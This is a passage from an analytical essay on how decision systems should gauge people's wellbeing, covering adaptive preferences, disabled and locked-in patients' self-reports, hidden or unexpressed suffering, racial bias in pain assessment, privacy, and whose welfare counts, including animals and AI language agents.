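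In *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* (2023), Jyani, Prinja and colleagues asked 2,311 adults in five Indian states to imagine living for ten years in a described state of ill health, and to say how much of that time they would give up to be perfectly healthy. Age, religion, state of residence and current illness affected the answers, but education and wealth did not. Sen's explanation for inequalities in reported illness was that people may not recognise a condition they already have. The researchers concluded that this can't account for the inequalities. That goes too far, because the interviewers told everyone what the condition was, so the study didn't test whether people would recognise it in themselves.

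### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, gives a narrower account of how preferences adapt. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. A utilitarian who goes by the fox's preferences would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his not wanting them is a poor justification for withholding them.

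Elster thought adaptive preferences came from an unconscious process, which *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The fox in the fable stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them. The women in Andhra Pradesh had never known any other way of living, so their contentment didn't arise this way, though many writers would still call their preferences adaptive.

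Elster contrasts sour grapes with character planning, in which people knowingly reshape their aims to fit their options. He notes that sour grapes usually involves thinking less of what one can't have, while character planning involves thinking more of the options that remain. Suppose a violinist damages her hand. If she tells herself that music was always overrated, that is sour grapes. If she decides to take up teaching and comes to love it, that is character planning, and Elster sees nothing wrong with it.

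### What disabled people report

Research on disability gives the most serious reason to doubt the third step of Sen's argument. In a 1999 study, Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities said their quality of life was good or excellent. Such answers differ from what other people expect, a mismatch Albrecht and Devlieger called the "disability paradox". *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease* adds that people who answered positively tended to have found new ways of coping and to focus on the abilities they still had, while those who answered negatively often reported pain and fatigue. So the respondents weren't simply content with whatever happened to them.

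A more extreme case is locked-in syndrome, in which a person is fully conscious but can hardly move or speak, and usually communicates by blinking or moving the eyes up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues invited 168 members of a French patients' association to answer a questionnaire that asked them to rate their wellbeing from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before they became locked in. Of the 65 people whose answers the researchers could use, 47 rated their wellbeing at 0 or above, typically at +3, and 18 rated it below 0, typically at −4.

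The scale makes it harder to dismiss the ratings as good only by the standards of a severe disability, because someone who answers +3 is comparing the present with the best time of their life, when they could walk and talk.

The main weakness of the survey of locked-in people is how many of them it is missing. Seventy-seven never replied, and the researchers excluded another 26 who gave incomplete answers. Those 26 had more pain and less education than those included. The share of invited people who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all 103 missing people were unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. The survey therefore can't show that most locked-in people are happy, though even 28% would surprise many people. Patients also had to answer through helpers, which may have discouraged some from complaining.

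Only half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, compared with 14% of the unhappy group. Bruno and colleagues admit that this complicates the claim that these patients are happy. A person may enjoy life and still not want to be resuscitated, but the answers also suggest that one rating can't capture everything people think about their lives. Only four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia said they wanted it.

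People who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or the unhappiest may have died sooner. Following the same patients over time can help separate these explanations, and Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) followed patients for six years in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that quality of life was stable or better for nearly 75% of the study's 39 patients. The degree of handicap at the start was unrelated to quality of life at the end. These results still leave out anyone who died during the six years.

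Disability scholars and campaigners object that outsiders treat successful adjustment as a mistake, and they often direct this complaint at doctors. *Caring for people with disability and human growth* cites studies in which over 80% of physicians who treated people with disabilities thought their patients had a poor quality of life. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review, found that adults with the condition rated their lives higher than others did on their behalf. The review suggests that these adults may have too little experience to compare their lives with anything else. But their carers have never lived with Down syndrome, so limited experience could just as well explain the carers' lower ratings.

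*A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people who live with the motor neurone disease ALS and a feeding tube, argues that disabled people answer questions about quality of life by naming the good things they still experience. They don't weigh these against the bad, or compare their lives with what came before. If so, a high rating is evidence that someone's life has real good in it, but not that nothing would improve it. Not everyone adjusts to becoming disabled. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites research in which it lowered wellbeing, for some people over the long term.

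The third step of Sen's argument looks false as a general rule. A woman with locked-in syndrome who has found new things to care about may really be doing well, partly because she has adapted. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that a person's contentment doesn't show that they have everything they need or that nobody has wronged them. Sen's argument about who gets help needs only this claim.

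### Telling the cases apart

A decision system might still want to believe the locked-in woman but question the exploited labourer's contentment, and it could do so by asking how each of them came to be content. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Ben Colburn (2011) argues that Elster never found a principled line between sour grapes and character planning. The difference can't be that one process is unconscious, since people seldom make themselves hungry or sleepy on purpose and nobody objects to those desires. Approving of one's desires on reflection isn't enough either. In an example Colburn borrows from Marilyn Friedman, a woman brought up to be obedient hates washing the dishes but wishes she didn't, and her resentment may be more truly her own than her wish to be rid of it.

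Colburn argues that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, so the explanation of the preference has to stay hidden from the person who has it. The fox, for example, can't go on calling the grapes sour while admitting that he does so only because they are too high. The violinist's love of teaching isn't adaptive in this sense, because it survives her knowing exactly why she took up teaching.

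This distinction makes sense in theory but is dangerous for an official to apply. If the labourer denies that anything hidden has shaped his contentment, the official can say that the labourer would deny it either way. Covert influence also shows only that a preference isn't fully the person's own, and the option the person stopped wanting may really have been a bad one.

Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed and autonomous suggests another test, which is to tell people the relevant facts, offer them real alternatives and see what changes. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds when they learned more, and afterwards would not go back. This test is the least paternalistic because the people concerned judge for themselves. Their teachers could still push them towards a particular answer, and Nussbaum notes that critics accuse feminists of brainwashing women who already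 had their own ideas. That charge would be stronger if the programme had given the women new complaints but nothing they valued.

*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* discusses a mother who can't feed her daughter and wants her to marry a man with a secure income because the girl's survival depends on it. The paper argues that forced choices like this are not adaptive preferences, though some philosophers would classify the mother's preference as one. She might well refuse the match if someone gave the family enough to eat, but no amount of information would have the same effect.

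Passing this test can mean that a person stays content after learning of an alternative, or that he would still choose to go without it. A man who gets about on crutches may be just as content after hearing about wheelchairs and still accept one at once, so he would pass in the first sense and fail in the second. For a system that hands out wheelchairs, his acceptance is more useful to know than his contentment.

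Nussbaum and Serene Khader look instead at what the preference is for. Nussbaum starts from a list of things she thinks every person should be able to do and be. She rejects the view that all existing preferences count equally, because it implies that Jayamma's low wages should stay as they are. She also rejects the view that what people want is irrelevant. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader says that an adaptive preference is faulty because it doesn't lead to a flourishing life. She doesn't accuse oppressed people of lacking autonomy, and thinks they often choose reasonably from the few options they have.

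A test of flourishing is easier to apply than one that depends on hidden causes, since an official can check whether a child is malnourished without explaining her mother's state of mind. But somebody has to decide what flourishing includes. If it requires being able to walk, everyone with locked-in syndrome fails the test, whatever they report. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, criticizes Sen's view as paternalistic. His view departs from the traditional liberal presumption that people's choices are a reasonable guide to what they value.

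Nussbaum replies that her political goal is to make people able to do the things on her list, not to force them to. A government can pipe clean water to a village and let people keep using the well. This removes most of the coercion, but some paternalism remains when money is short. If the villagers ask for a temple and the government builds the water pipe instead, it overrules their choice about how to spend the money, even though nobody has to drink the water.

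### Tiny Tim's wheelchair

In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989) discusses Tiny Tim, the disabled and cheerful boy from Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. Tim is happy by any standard, so a charity that helped only the dissatisfied would not buy him a wheelchair. A charity that sought the largest gain in happiness might not buy him one either. If a wheelchair would raise Tim's happiness from 9 to 9.2, and the same money would raise a grumpy man with healthy legs from 4 to 5, the charity would give the money to the grumpy man.

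Cohen thinks that people who believe in equality would offer Tim the wheelchair without first asking how happy he was, and would not withdraw the offer on learning that he was happy. Tim's claim to a wheelchair seems sound even though we already know he is happy. This counts against the objection that they skip the question only because disabled people are usually unhappy and checking each case costs too much. Cohen allows that many miserable able-bodied people might have a stronger claim than Tim if money could cure their misery.

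A defender of desire fulfilment can explain Tim's claim more easily, by saying that he wants to get about and can't. But that explanation fails if Tim has stopped wanting to, as Sen expects of people who see no chance of getting what they lack.

Cohen still thought satisfaction matters. He also imagined a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards. An expensive medicine would prevent the pain, and it seems right to give it to him, though he has no shortage of ability. Cohen therefore wanted people to have equal access to "advantage", which includes welfare among other things.

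If officials take disabled people's happiness at face value, they may refuse them wheelchairs, but if they discount it, they may treat disabled lives as worth less. The second risk matters when lives are at stake. *Disability, discrimination and death* considers whether hospitals may ration life-saving treatment for disabled newborn babies, and notes that critics could cite the disability paradox as evidence that disability is less bad than most people think. A decision system can avoid both mistakes by asking separately how good a person's life is and what would improve it. A disabled person is the best witness to how good their own life is, but their cheerfulness doesn't settle whether a wheelchair would let them go to places they can't reach now.

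### What a system could observe instead

Sen proposes looking at what people manage to do and be, which he calls their functionings, and at what they are able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities. Being well nourished is a functioning, and so is appearing in public without shame. Sen takes the second example from Adam Smith, who saw that the clothes it requires depend on local custom. Counting possessions isn't enough to measure functionings. Sen describes two poor men, one of whom earns and eats more than the other but is worse nourished because he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease.

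Officials can check many functionings by weighing children or recording deaths, without asking anyone how they feel. Cohen jokes about an inspector from the "Ministry of Equality" who calls to ask whether you are unusually happy today. Capabilities are harder to observe. If one woman stays at home all day because she likes it and another because her husband forbids her to leave, an official can't tell the difference from a record of where they go.

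A system that adopts Sen's approach loses the convenience of a single score. If one village does better than another in some respects and no worse in any, it ranks higher. But if people in one live longer while those in the other are better educated, neither ranks higher until someone decides how much each counts. The system also defers less to people's own verdicts, and it can miss pain like that of the man with the bad arms unless it measures feelings too. Sen himself counts happiness among the things that matter.

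The ministry could ask the villagers to decide how to weigh health against education. That would restore some of their authority, but people who had never been to school might give schooling little weight because they had learned not to hope for it.

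## Suffering that people hide or cannot express

The malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh apparently felt no distress about their condition. In other cases people do suffer, but a decision system has no usable sign of it. For example, four patients on a hospital ward might all be in severe pain. One man says he is fine because he doesn't want to be a nuisance. A woman with advanced dementia can't find the words. Another woman tells a nurse that her pain is eight out of ten, but the nurse thinks she is exaggerating and writes down four. The last patient is in a side room that nobody has visited since noon.

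All four charts look reassuring, but a remedy for one patient may not help the others. A private conversation might help the man who says he is fine, but it would not help the woman with dementia, and the woman who said eight has already had one.

### Hiding it

People hide their suffering often enough to distort what they believe about each other. *Misery has more company than people think* (Jordan et al., 2011) found that young people kept their negative emotions more private than their positive ones. They also underestimated how many of their peers had been through common unhappy experiences, but did not underestimate common happy ones. They made this error even about people they knew well, partly because those people suppressed their negative emotions.

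Participants who thought unhappiness was rare also tended to be lonelier and less satisfied with their own lives. This is only a correlation, but if people judge their lives by how others seem to be doing, hidden suffering may lower the life satisfaction of those who don't notice it.

Other research seems to find the opposite. In *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception*, Genzer, Rubin and colleagues (2025) asked 1,219 Israelis to watch videos of people telling emotional stories from their own lives and rate the storytellers' feelings. Viewers rated the feelings as more intense than the storytellers themselves did, and overrated negative emotions nearly seven times as much as positive ones. This comparison is accurate only if the storytellers rated their own feelings correctly. If they played them down, the viewers might have been right. Genzer and colleagues doubt this explanation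 because the overrating appeared across texts, videos and live conversations, even though people have reasons to exaggerate their feelings in some settings and understate them in others.

The two findings are compatible because Jordan's participants guessed how many people had bad experiences, while Genzer's judged how strongly someone felt about an experience that person had just described. *The Complex Misestimation of Others' Emotions* (2025), which repeated two of Jordan's studies with a plan registered in advance, reports both errors.

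Overlooking hidden misery and overestimating visible misery could together badly misdirect help. Suppose that 30 of 100 students are miserable, each at level 6, and that half of them hide it. A counsellor sees 15 miserable students and judges each to be at level 8. Her total is 15 × 8 = 120, but the true total is 30 × 6 = 180. She gives the 15 students she sees more attention than their misery calls for and gives the other 15 none.

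Hiding suffering is most dangerous when people are thinking of suicide. Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003), in *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, reviewed the records of 76 American patients who died by suicide in hospital or just after leaving it. The notes recorded what 50 of them had last told staff about suicidal thoughts, and 78% of those 50 had denied having any. Twenty-one of the 76 had an agreement with staff not to harm themselves.

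Some of those denials may have been true at the time, since the patients' symptoms often eased for a while and then returned. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies and found that about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment, though that assessment often took place years before the death. McHugh says in *Suicidal thoughts not a reliable warning of suicide* (Cambridge University Press) that some people hide these feelings out of shame or because they don't want anyone to stop them, while others act after having suicidal thoughts for only a short time.

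The evidence of hiding is clearer when people tell a researcher what they kept from a clinician. *Non-disclosing youth* surveyed 513 young people who had been in therapy and found that 39% had never told their clinician about their suicidal thoughts, most often because they feared it would not stay confidential. *Characterizing Silence* mentions the wish to avoid hospital as another reason, and cites a study in which 22% of adolescents with suicidal thoughts had told nobody at all. Adults may be more open. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) found that about three quarters of 1,074 adults who had ever had such thoughts had told someone. Black and Hispanic people were less likely than white people to have told anyone, so a system that relies on disclosure would miss some groups more than others.

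Many autistic people hide distress as part of what they call masking. They may force themselves to make eye contact, copy other people's expressions, rehearse small talk, or suppress the rocking and hand movements that calm them, often to avoid bullying or to keep a job. Surveys have found more anxiety and depression among autistic adults who mask more, but anxious people may also have more reason to mask, and the surveys can't easily separate cause from effect. A pupil who seems calm and cheerful to a teacher may have spent hours working to appear that way, and may break down only at home. Even when autistic people don't mask, observers who expect the usual expressions may misread their natural ones.

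Many people hide their pain because their jobs require it, unlike Putnam's super-spartans, who did so for ideological reasons. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described how airlines trained flight attendants to smile at rude passengers. She distinguished surface acting, in which workers change only what they show, from deep acting, in which they try to feel what the job requires. If deep acting succeeds, the smile is sincere, but no one could distinguish it from an insincere smile using footage from a camera in the cabin.

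Expecting people to be cheerful may also make them feel worse. *Feeling Bad About Being Sad* (Bastian, Kuppens and colleagues) reports four studies in which people who thought others expected them not to feel sad had more negative emotion and lower wellbeing. An office that insists on cheerfulness could therefore make its staff unhappier and less likely to show it.

### Being unable to show it

Until the 1980s, surgeons in many hospitals operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia, because they feared that anaesthetics would kill a frail baby. Many also believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature to feel pain, and that crying and thrashing were reflexes. Surgeons often gave the babies a drug that paralysed them, so they could not cry or thrash during the operation.

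In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a small randomised trial with premature babies who needed surgery on a blood vessel near the heart. All the babies received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug, and half also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. Those given fentanyl had much smaller hormonal stress responses and fewer complications. These results made it harder to argue that withholding the opioid was safer, even for a sceptic who doubted that stress hormones showed pain. Since pain relief also seemed to help babies recover, there was little reason to risk assuming that they could not feel pain.

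People with advanced dementia may be unable to understand a question about pain, remember the pain they had an hour ago or put it into words. Nurses can use observer scales instead. One of these, PAINAD, gives 0 to 2 points each for breathing, moaning or crying, facial expression, body language and how hard the person is to console. The total runs from 0 to 10, like many patients' own ratings, but the two aren't equivalent. A resident who scores 2 may have mild pain, or may have severe pain and respond by going quiet. Fear or hunger can also raise the score.

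One way to detect pain that people cannot express is to treat possible pain and see what changes. Bettina Husebo and colleagues did this in a trial, published in 2011, of 352 Norwegian nursing-home residents with moderate or severe dementia and disturbed behaviour. Some units gave pain treatment for eight weeks, while others gave their usual care. Agitation fell by an average of 17% in the treated group. Some of the drugs can reduce agitation by making people drowsy, but most of the treated residents received paracetamol, which is not a sedative. The most likely explanation is that some of the disturbed behaviour was a sign of pain.

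Patients who don't respond at all after a brain injury are the hardest to judge. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 353 adults at six centres. Staff tested each patient at the bedside for any response to commands. Then they gave the patient a command, such as to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, and used fMRI or scalp electrodes to look for matching brain activity. Of the 241 patients who didn't respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) showed brain activity that matched the commands.

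The 25% is not an estimate for all such patients, because families or staff had brought many of these people to specialist centres. The figure ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. Just over half of the 60 also showed some awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes, although they obeyed no commands.

The test also misses many people who can follow commands. Among 112 patients who responded to commands at the bedside, it detected a response in only 43, or 38%, so a negative scan is weak evidence that a patient cannot follow them. If the test missed the same proportion in the unresponsive group and never gave a false alarm, about two thirds of that group (25/38) would have the ability, but the groups are too different to rely on that figure. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, describes a patient who failed a test of this kind and later recovered enough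 to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

A positive scan is good evidence of awareness, but not of suffering. To imagine tennis on request, a patient has to understand speech, remember an instruction and keep concentrating. She could do that while comfortable, in agony or extremely bored. The locked-in patients mentioned earlier rated their wellbeing at +3 even though they were fully aware and could barely move. Failing the test doesn't rule out pain either, since a person can feel pain without being able to follow instructions. Some researchers think deeper parts of the brain can support pain and fear even when the outer layer is badly damaged, though others disagree.

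Hawkins, a specialist in palliative care, adds that frightening thoughts may be worse than pain. People usually cope with such thoughts by distracting themselves, and someone who can't move or speak has few ways to do so. Some patients who pass the test can answer yes-or-no questions by imagining one activity for yes and another for no, so the obvious next step is to ask them whether they are in pain. Most unresponsive patients can't yet answer this way, and those who can tire quickly.

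### Signs that observers discount

Some unresponsive patients grimace or cry, but, as Hawkins notes, many clinicians regard this as a reflex, much as surgeons once regarded the crying of babies. It is sometimes right to discount a sign. The clinic nurse, for example, should discount a frown if the lights are too bright. But discounting a sign is unfair when it depends on a mistaken belief about the kind of person giving it.

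The best-documented example is race and pain in the United States. In two studies published in 2016, Hoffman and colleagues tested whether false beliefs about biology affect how people rate pain. *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population* reports that white members of the public who strongly endorsed such beliefs gave lower pain ratings to Black people than to white people. The second study surveyed white medical students and residents, and about half held some of the beliefs. Those who held them rated Black patients' pain lower and recommended worse treatment for it. *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024) reports that the second study surveyed 222 people, and that 40% of the first- and second-year students thought Black people have thicker skin than white people.

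The medical students and residents who rejected these beliefs rated Black patients' pain higher than white patients', and their treatment recommendations showed no bias. The study therefore shows that some white clinicians underrate Black patients' pain, not that white clinicians in general do. An average could hide this because the two groups' errors run in opposite directions. A hospital that checked only whether its average ratings were equal might find nothing wrong, even if patients' care depended on which clinician was on duty.

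Earlier experiments in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found a broader bias, with both white and Black Americans, including nurses, assuming that Black people feel less pain than white people. Two of the experiments traced this to perceived status rather than race itself. People seem to assume that hardship toughens a person, so they attribute the least pain to those who have had the hardest lives. The paper also found that American football teams listed injured Black players as more likely to play in the next game than injured white players, but this is weaker evidence because players of different races may also differ in their positions and injuries.

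Kelly Hoffman worked on both projects, so neither is an independent replication of the other, and both relied mostly on judgements about imaginary patients. Hospital records provide some evidence about real patients. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism*, a review, cites an emergency-room study in which Black patients with broken limbs were less likely than white patients to receive painkillers, although both groups reported similar pain. Broken limbs are a good test because they are known to be painful.

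Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, say that pain is probably undertreated both because doctors rate it too low and because they recognise it but still treat it less. Better pain measurement would help only with the first problem. Deb and Rodman also warn that large language models encode racial biases and may perpetuate racially biased medicine. If a hospital trained a model on its doctors' pain scores, the model could learn to underrate the same patients' pain.

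### When nobody looks

A patient who is willing and able to tell a fair doctor that he is suffering may never be asked. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* examined the hospital records of people in Sweden who had received specialist care for physical illnesses and later died by suicide. Only 24% had any record of suicidal thoughts or behaviour from that care in their last two years, even counting passing remarks to any member of staff. About a third had seen a doctor in specialist care in the last month of life, and most of these patients had no assessment of suicide risk.

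We can't tell from the records what the patients would have said. Some would have denied everything, as Busch's patients did, and others may not yet have had such thoughts. A blank on a form looks the same whether the patient said no or nobody asked. A decision system that treats an unasked question as a "no" will count people as fine wherever it asks the fewest questions. An office that waits for formal complaints makes the same mistake, since some groups complain far less than others.

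The system has to record whether anyone checked for suffering, as well as what they found. If 200 patients answered a question about distress and another 800 were never asked, the system should count the 800 as unknown. The hospital could then ask a random sample of them to estimate how many are in distress.

### Asking again, and asking in private

People who hide distress often reveal it later. Clinicians interviewed for *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* said that some clients from military backgrounds denied suicidal thoughts on their first forms but spoke of them after several sessions, once they trusted the clinician. Patients also sometimes deny what they disclosed before. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure* searched more than 23,000 hospital visits by young people and found 74 cases in which a patient denied a suicide attempt they had disclosed at an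 earlier visit. Such denials were more common when the patient had come in with a physical problem. Hospitals should therefore not simply replace earlier answers with the latest one.

Privacy helps only if people believe in it, and a therapist can't honestly promise to keep quiet about an immediate danger. A ministry that only needs to know how common hidden misery is can offer a much stronger promise. Statisticians call the method randomised response. Each pupil in a school tosses a coin where nobody can see it. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. If *d* is the share who are miserable, the share who say yes is

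*y* = 1/2 + *d*/2, so *d* = 2*y* − 1.

If 600 of 1,000 pupils say yes, about 200 of them are miserable. Nobody can tell which ones, because any "yes" may have come from the coin. The coin also makes the estimate less precise, with a typical error of three percentage points instead of just over one. The method cannot direct help to particular pupils, so the school would still have to offer counselling to everyone and wait for pupils to come.

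### Other signs and circumstances

When people's words are unreliable, other signs may indicate suffering. Busch and colleagues found severe anxiety or agitation in the records of 79% of the patients who died, including many who had denied suicidal thoughts. In Berman's *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, a study of 157 patients who died by suicide, clinicians had also noted anxiety or agitation in most of them during their last month. Neither study compared these patients with similar ones who lived, so the figures do not show how well the sign identifies patients in danger. If 79% of all the patients on the same wards were just as agitated, agitation would not help predict who was going to die. It would still be a sign of suffering, and Busch and colleagues thought staff had undertreated it.

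Circumstances can also cast doubt on a denial. Psychiatric News (2018) reports on 128 people in Tennessee who survived self-inflicted gunshot wounds. Twenty-nine percent denied attempting suicide. Some of them had surely shot themselves by accident, but in about 40% of the denials psychiatric staff thought the circumstances were suspicious, sometimes because a witness disagreed or the patient's story changed. Patients who denied an attempt were more than ten times as likely to go home instead of into inpatient care.

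Inferring suffering from people's circumstances works well when nearly everyone reacts to those circumstances in the same way. A child with a broken arm is almost certainly in pain, whatever her face shows. The same method works badly for judging how good someone's whole life is. Most doctors in the disability research thought their disabled patients had a poor quality of life, and many of the patients disagreed. An observer who trusts circumstances over testimony will find suffering in people who have none, and may tell them they are in denial when they say they are not suffering.

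### When to assume suffering

Sometimes no further evidence is available, and the system still has to act. Let *p* be the probability that a patient is suffering, *M* the harm of leaving real suffering untreated, and *F* the harm of treating someone who isn't suffering. Treating is better on average when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If untreated agony is nine times as bad as an unnecessary dose of painkiller, a doctor should give the dose whenever the chance of agony is above 10%. Genzer and colleagues suggest that people overrate each other's negative feelings for a similar reason, since ignoring a baby's cry has usually done more harm than responding when the baby didn't need help.

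Hawkins argues that we should presume unresponsive patients are conscious and seriously consider pain relief for all of them, whatever their scans show. The case is strong, but *F* is not zero, because painkillers can make patients drowsy, which may interfere with rehabilitation and hide the first signs of recovery. The balance can also change from month to month, so the decision needs regular review. A quiet room, music and a relative's voice have almost no downside by comparison, and hospitals can offer them without determining whether the patient is aware.

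False alarms seem to be a much bigger problem in suicide prevention. In the studies that McHugh and colleagues pooled, 1.7% of people who expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide over an average of nine years. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found such thoughts in 76.4% of emergency psychiatric patients, with only a very weak link to suicide. A hospital that detained everyone who mentioned suicidal thoughts would hold dozens of people for each one who would have died, and the rest might learn to say nothing next time.

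But these alarms are false only as predictions of death. As McHugh and colleagues point out, a patient who speaks of suicide is communicating distress, so a system meant to detect suffering is right to flag that patient. The right threshold also depends on how the system responds to an alarm. An hour's conversation does little harm to someone who didn't need it, so *F* is small and the system can offer one on slight evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence to lock someone up.

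### The right not to have one's feelings read

So far the calculation has left out that many people care a great deal about choosing who knows they are suffering. A man who hides his grief from his colleagues may want one place where nobody pities him. A woman may hide her pain so that her children can enjoy a last holiday with her. A system that read their feelings from a camera or from their messages would take that choice away from them, just as accurate emotion recognition at work would take it from employees.

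Someone who counts only felt satisfaction can object to secretly monitoring a man who hides his grief on the ground that surveillance makes people anxious, but that objection fails if they never find out. The desire theory gives a stronger reason to object, because the man wants his grief to stay private and the monitoring frustrates that desire even if he never learns of it. Others would say he has a right to privacy that doesn't depend on his wellbeing.

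Asking intrudes much less than reading, because the man can decline to answer or say that he is fine, and he has a right to say so even if it is false. A question can still be unwelcome, and a manager's "Are you happy here?" is hard to refuse. If an adult understands an offer of help and turns it down, that decision should usually be respected unless there is good reason to think that a life is in danger.

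Unlike the grieving man, who has already said what he wants others to know, the unresponsive patient has not chosen silence, and a scan may be her only way to communicate. Her family has to consent on her behalf, and most people would presumably want someone to look. A baby isn't hiding anything either, so reading its face is an attempt to learn what it cannot say.

Privacy does not excuse the other failures on the ward. The woman who rated her pain at eight had told the nurse what the nurse needed to know, and the patient in the side room would have welcomed a visit. Before buying software to detect concealed pain, a hospital could check how often its staff record a lower number than the patient gave, and how many hours pass before anyone asks a patient about pain.

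## Whose satisfaction is counted, and how it is added up

Before a decision system can add up satisfaction, someone has to settle whose satisfaction to count. Many decisions affect people who aren't on any organization's list, such as a hospital's list of patients. In *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, Whittington and MacRae (1986) called this the question of standing, a term they borrowed from the law, where a person with standing may take part in a court case.

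The people who set up a system can't put off deciding whose satisfaction counts and leave it to the system. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) points out that any procedure for deciding who counts already includes some people and leaves others out. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Baum is writing about machines that learn their ethics from people, but a ministry has the same problem if it surveys residents about whom to survey.

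### People who pay and people who bear the effects

One answer is to count only those who use a system or pay for it. Dobes, in *A cross-border perspective on 'standing' in cost-benefit analysis*, suggests that the usual practice of counting a nation's own citizens rests on the idea that benefits should count only for the people whose taxes pay for the project. A town that raises money for a swimming pool owes its taxpayers something in return but seems to owe the next town nothing. The rule also gives officials a short list of people to consult.

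Officials don't consistently count only residents. When researchers asked Australian state officials whose time they would count in planning a road from the airport, the officials said everyone's, because they had no way to separate residents from visitors. Dobes, in *Defining Regional "Standing" for Cost–Benefit Analysis in Federated Countries*, treats this as an error that makes the road look better than it is. But he also doubts that a country would turn foreign tourists away from its emergency services, which makes it odd to leave them out when planning a cyclone shelter.

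The rule does worst when harm falls on people it leaves out. Dobes describes a legal version that counts only people who can go to court in the country concerned. If fumes from an American factory make Canadians ill, and they can't sue in an American court, the American analysis doesn't count their illness. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its occupants. They want to arrive sooner, but driving faster uses more energy, and most of the resulting harm falls on people outside the car.

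The choice of whom to count can greatly change the result. According to Legal Planet's *Whose Interests Count?* (2022), the Trump administration's estimate of the harm from climate change was about a tenth of the Obama administration's, mainly because it counted only harm inside the United States.

A second answer is to count everyone the decision affects. If dissatisfaction is bad for whoever has it, it is just as bad for someone who didn't pay for the decision. The townspeople have a good claim to swim in the pool because they paid for it, but that doesn't entitle them to drain its chlorine into the next town's river. Payment therefore seems to matter when sharing out benefits, but not when deciding whether a harm counts.

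Whittington and MacRae later objected that without borders the costs and benefits have no limit. But in practice, an analyst can stop tracing effects once the remaining ones are too small or uncertain to change which option ranks first. The effects of a swimming pool may only need tracing for a few miles, while those of carbon dioxide must be traced across the whole world and to people not yet born. Baum warns that future generations will get little weight unless designers include them from the start, because people tend to care less about events that are further off.

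Some analysts count outsiders' welfare only to the extent that insiders care about it. Dobes cites a textbook that allows an American analysis to include what Americans would pay to reduce acid rain in Canada, but not what Canadians want. Relying on other people's concern works fairly well for children, whose parents usually care a great deal, but it would have been a poor way to protect women's interests before they could vote. Whittington and MacRae list better ways to include those who can't speak for themselves. An analyst can count their welfare directly, or someone can represent them.

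### Animals

James held that any demand has a claim on others, however weak the creature that makes it. This suggests a third answer, which is to count every being that can feel. The argument extends the one for counting foreigners. If a stranger's pain matters because of what it is like for the stranger, a dog's pain matters for the same reason. Someone who wants to leave the dog out has to name a difference that makes its pain less bad. Being unable to make agreements or keep promises isn't such a difference, because babies can't do these things either and their pain still matters.

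Few people now think that an animal's pain counts for nothing. The harder disputes are about which signs show pain and how much that pain should count. Researchers can study an animal's preferences by seeing what it will give up. Hermit crabs that receive small electric shocks, for example, leave a poor shell more readily than a good one. A crab that weighs the shock against the shell is responding more flexibly than a fixed reflex would allow, though the experiment can't show that the shock hurts.

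Even a small weight per animal can matter when there are many animals. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time. If one chicken counted for a hundredth as much as one person, all chickens together would count for more than 200 million people. Nobody has a well-supported figure for that weight, and a system that leaves chickens out in effect sets it at zero.

### AI systems

People dispute both what counts as a sign of wellbeing in AI systems and whether those systems have moral standing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing systems probably have wellbeing. They focus on language agents, programs that use a language model to record observations, form plans and act on them. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident and asked what they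 would like to do at the party.

On many theories, wanting something means being disposed to bring it about, given what one believes. If those theories are right, the agent wanted the party. If wellbeing also consists in getting what one wants, the agent was better off when the party went ahead.

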